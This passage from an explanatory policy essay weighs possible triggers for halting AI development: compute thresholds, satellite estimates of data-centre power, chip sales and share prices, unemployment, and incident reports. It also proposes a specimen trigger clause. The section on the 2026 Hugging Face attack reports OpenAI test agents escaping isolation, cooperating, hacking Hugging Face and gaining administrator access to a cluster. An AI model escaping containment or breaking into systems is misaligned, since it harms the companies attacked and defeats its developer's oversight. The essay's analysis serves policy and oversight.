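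20,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁶

That is just above California's threshold. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would perform 0.92 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not apply. The developer has records of its chips' utilisation, but an outsider would have to guess it.

The other method estimates training computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

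The total also depends on which operations count. The preamble to the European law includes those used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If the main training run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the synthetic data another 3 × 10²⁴, the total would pass the European threshold, though the training run alone would not. California's definition covers the original run and later fine-tuning but does not mention synthetic data. A developer near a threshold would therefore have honest reasons to prefer one count over another.

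The developer makes this measurement, usually once for each model, and could understate the result. Regulators can ask for records, but the public can't check the result for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers don't publish how many chips they used, for how long, or how large the models are. Even after a thorough analysis of a data centre, Epoch sometimes can't tell which company uses it or how much of it that company uses, because rental agreements are often secret. Companies also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments, so the public can't work out how many chips trained a particular model just from knowing that a company has 100,000 of them.

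Compute is a reasonable guide to danger only while it tracks capability, and better training methods weaken that link. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, about the rate that researchers estimated for language models in 2024. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below California's threshold. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too lax as it lets through increasingly capable models, whereas the Dow's 250-point threshold became too strict as share prices rose.

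Lawmakers could regularly lower the compute threshold, but a lower threshold would also catch more harmless models. This matters little if crossing it only triggers paperwork. But a halt triggered at 10²⁵ operations would already have stopped development in 2023, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about twice that.

### Data centres seen from above

A data centre is much harder to hide than a training run. Epoch estimates the power of large AI sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. On the images, its staff look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Then they count the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

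IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, and peak PUE is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 211.7 megawatts. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1, Epoch's estimate means the computers can use about 191 megawatts. Multiplying that by 1.2, Epoch's usual PUE for companies like Google, gives roughly 230 megawatts for the whole building.

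Few estimates can be checked this closely. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 191 megawatts, the true value could easily be anywhere from 137 to 268. Six sources gave figures of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building for a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was far too high because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

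A company that had to stop building at a particular number of megawatts would use such errors to dispute the measurement. It could also dispute the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to read the images. Epoch also has no strict limit on the distance between buildings that it counts as one data centre, only a rule of thumb of less than 10 kilometres, so a developer could put its next building 11 kilometres away and argue that it is a separate site.

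A gigawatt data center is still hard to fake. Companies could conceal their cooling equipment, and the standard Amazon building already has none that is obvious from above, but they would also have to hide construction work, power lines and permits. Epoch last updated its database on 23 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a delay of a few weeks does little harm because the largest sites take longer than that to build.

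Coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch estimates that its database includes about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 78%) and that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Yet a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could supply substantial training compute, performing 10²⁶ operations in two weeks. One of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers draws about 1,200 watts, or roughly 2,100 watts including Epoch's allowance for surrounding equipment, so the site could run about 48,000 of them. The two-week figure assumes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 35% utilisation.

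The total power of AI data centres indicates how much AI work companies could do. A threshold for it might suit someone who wanted to slow the whole industry, but it would not distinguish a data centre used to train a dangerous model from one used to answer homework questions.

### Chip sales and share prices

Chip sales give an earlier view of the same build-up. Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026 that its data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. The company supplies the figure itself, but auditors examine its annual accounts and lying to investors is a crime, so the figure is better protected than a developer's safety policy. That protection is imperfect, and three days later news broke that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting (Exame, 2026). Nvidia also publishes the figure only quarterly, and it excludes chips that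 Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Nvidia's share price has none of these faults, because it comes from the same kind of trading as the S&P 500 and anyone can see it all day. But it moved a great deal in November 2026 for reasons that had little to do with whether AI was becoming dangerous.

Nvidia's shares fell from a record close of $239.24 on 6 October to $200.13 by 4 November. The next day they fell almost 8% during trading. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* listed analysts' explanations, including election results that might slow data-centre construction, chips stranded in Hong Kong, and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. On 12 November the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal conduct that broke the company's code, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. The shares fell as much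 as 14.3% that day (finanzen.at, *Why Nvidia Stock Crashed Today*, 2026) and closed 4.34% lower. Two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, each gained more than 5% (finanzen.at, *Stock Market Today, Nov. 12*, 2026), so investors had evidently not lost confidence in AI chips.

Nvidia's shares lost another 2.89% on 18 November, the day after the company announced that its revenue had doubled, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 18* (2026). They fell 14% on 20 November, when the accounting news came out. Nobody disputed these prices, but a rule that halted AI training after a 10% fall in Nvidia's shares would have been triggered by a report about bookkeeping.

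It isn't clear whether a rise or a fall should worry people. A rise could mean that AI is progressing quickly, or that Nvidia has raised its prices. A fall could mean that AI has disappointed buyers, or that governments have become afraid of it and may restrict it.

The trigger would also change the price. If a sharp fall halted AI training, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips during the halt, so traders would have a reason to sell as the price neared the threshold. This is the same magnet effect, but traders would have a stronger reason to sell than they do before a 15-minute pause in trading. If a rise triggered the halt, traders would hesitate to buy near the threshold, and the price might never reach it, even if AI advanced quickly.

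### Unemployment and the Sahm rule

For people who worry about jobs more than hacking or weapons, unemployment is a more natural measure. It already has a well-known numerical trigger. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 that the United States government should automatically send money to households when unemployment rose quickly. Her condition became known as the Sahm rule:

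Average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

In May, June and July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest earlier average was 3.6%, a difference of 0.53 percentage points, which met the condition. Economists accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about what it meant. Sahm herself doubted that a recession had begun, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, and no recession followed. Congress had never adopted her proposal, so meeting the condition did not trigger any spending.

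The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the unemployment rate each month from a survey of about 60,000 households. No employer or AI company could easily falsify it, but it can fail in other ways. The bureau published no rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey. Anyone applying the Sahm rule would have had to decide how to handle the missing month.

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Such revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. These revisions would not have changed the result of the Sahm rule, which uses the unemployment rate, because that rate comes from a different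 survey.

But the dismissal shows that an official statistic is vulnerable in a way that a share index is not. The jobs figure was an estimate that the bureau could revise, and the president removed the official responsible for it when the figure was merely embarrassing. He or a successor would have a stronger motive to do so if the figure could trigger a halt to a large industry.

Unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and a trigger based on it would have halted AI laboratories that had not caused the job losses. The trigger could count only losses in jobs that AI can do, but someone would have to choose those jobs, and people who stood to gain or lose from a halt would dispute the choice.

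### The attack on Hugging Face

Recorded incidents avoid the problem of distant causes because they concern harm that has already happened. The most serious so far began during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Its agents broke out of their isolated computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the other accounts give these dates:

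| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices such access around this time |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, but the staff responding don't grasp that agents are cooperating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
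| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

A trigger based on agents escaping from a test could have fired on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, but only OpenAI had the evidence. The company later acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). A public rule would have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising in May what the company fully understood only in hindsight.

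On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had attacked the company from start to finish. The disclosure drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing break-in. That might have been enough to show that AI had attacked someone, but not whose development should stop. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved and said it could have been a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an openly available one. The attack actually came from a developer's own test, a possibility Hugging Face had not mentioned.

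On 21 July, ten days after the attack began, OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility and the victim agreed. That was the earliest date on which a trigger could have been reached without dispute. An admission is strong evidence when it harms whoever makes it. A trigger would increase that harm, so a company facing an automatic halt might take longer to conclude that it was responsible.

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but people continued to disagree about the details. Fortune (2026) noted that three days after the admission, neither company had published the exact date of the attack. When Reuters reported that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' role for about a week, a spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI first referred to a "pre-release model" and a week later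 said it had never intended to release it. A trigger that depended on the model's status, or on why the agents had acted, would have been open to dispute for weeks.

Independent confirmation did not come until 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms, limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. The AI models they used to analyse the records often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The report adds much detail about how the agents cooperated, but it was not needed to establish who had attacked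 Hugging Face.

Incident reports can also be incomplete because federal law does not require them. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, told the newspaper that he could not know whether the attack was unprecedented because reporting was still voluntary. California, however, has required reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody died in the July attack, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether a hacking test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

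### A specimen trigger clause

An incident trigger would be harder to dispute if it depended on matching records rather than on words like "deceives". The following clause is an illustration, and no government or company has adopted it:

1. An organisation that finds an AI-driven break-in may report it to a public register, with a sample of the attacker's commands and the times at which they ran.
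2. The register sends the sample to every large AI developer. Within 24 hours each developer searches the records of agents it was running for training or testing, and publishes whether it found a match.
3. The trigger is reached when the match shows that a developer's agent ran code on the organisation's servers without permission. One organisation is enough.
4. That developer stops all training and testing in which its models can run code.
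5. The halt ends after 14 days.

If Hugging Face had filed such a report with its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI would have had to answer by 17 July. That could have made a difference, because the agents were still active inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to one of its computer clusters on 19 July. OpenAI later delayed some training runs on its own initiative.

| Property | Lines | Met? | Reason |
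|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributors | 1, 2 | Partly | The victim is independent, but the developer searches its own records |
| Continuous publication | 1, 2 | No | There is no reading until someone discovers a break-in |
| Known formula | 2, 3 | Partly | Software can match commands, but permission may be unclear |
| Fixed threshold | 3 | Yes | One organisation |
| No certifier | 2, 3 | Partly | No official declares a breach, but the halt depends on the developer's answer |
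| Short, reversible response | 4, 5 | Partly | The halt ends by itself, but a competitor may gain two weeks |
| Closeness to the harm | 3 | Partly | It records a real break-in but misses other dangers |

Line 2 is the weakest because a developer could search its records badly or lie about what it found, and the victim could not check. Keeping a copy of the records with an outside auditor would help, though developers would object to sharing so much information about unreleased models.

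The threshold of one organisation in line 3 avoids some arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents also ran code in an application that a customer had built on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. People could disagree about whether Modal or its customer was the victim, and whether entering an account counts as running code on a server. They would not need to settle this, because Hugging Face is already on the list and is enough to meet the threshold. If only the doubtful cases had occurred, the clause would have caused the kind of dispute it was meant to prevent.

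Line 2 covers only agents that the developer was running, so nobody has to determine what an agent intended or whether a person directed it. This limit also stops a competitor from halting OpenAI by using OpenAI's public model to break into someone's server. However, it means that Line 2 does not cover criminals who do the same thing with a model they have rented or stolen.

Replacing line 3 with a 10% fall in Nvidia's shares would prevent almost all disputes over the reading, but it would have halted training on 20 November because of an accounting investigation. Replacing it with "a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe" would come much closer to what people fear, and would require experts to decide whether a model had reached that point. The current clause falls between the two. It would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face, but a model that taught a customer to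 make a biological weapon without breaking into any computer systems would never trigger it.
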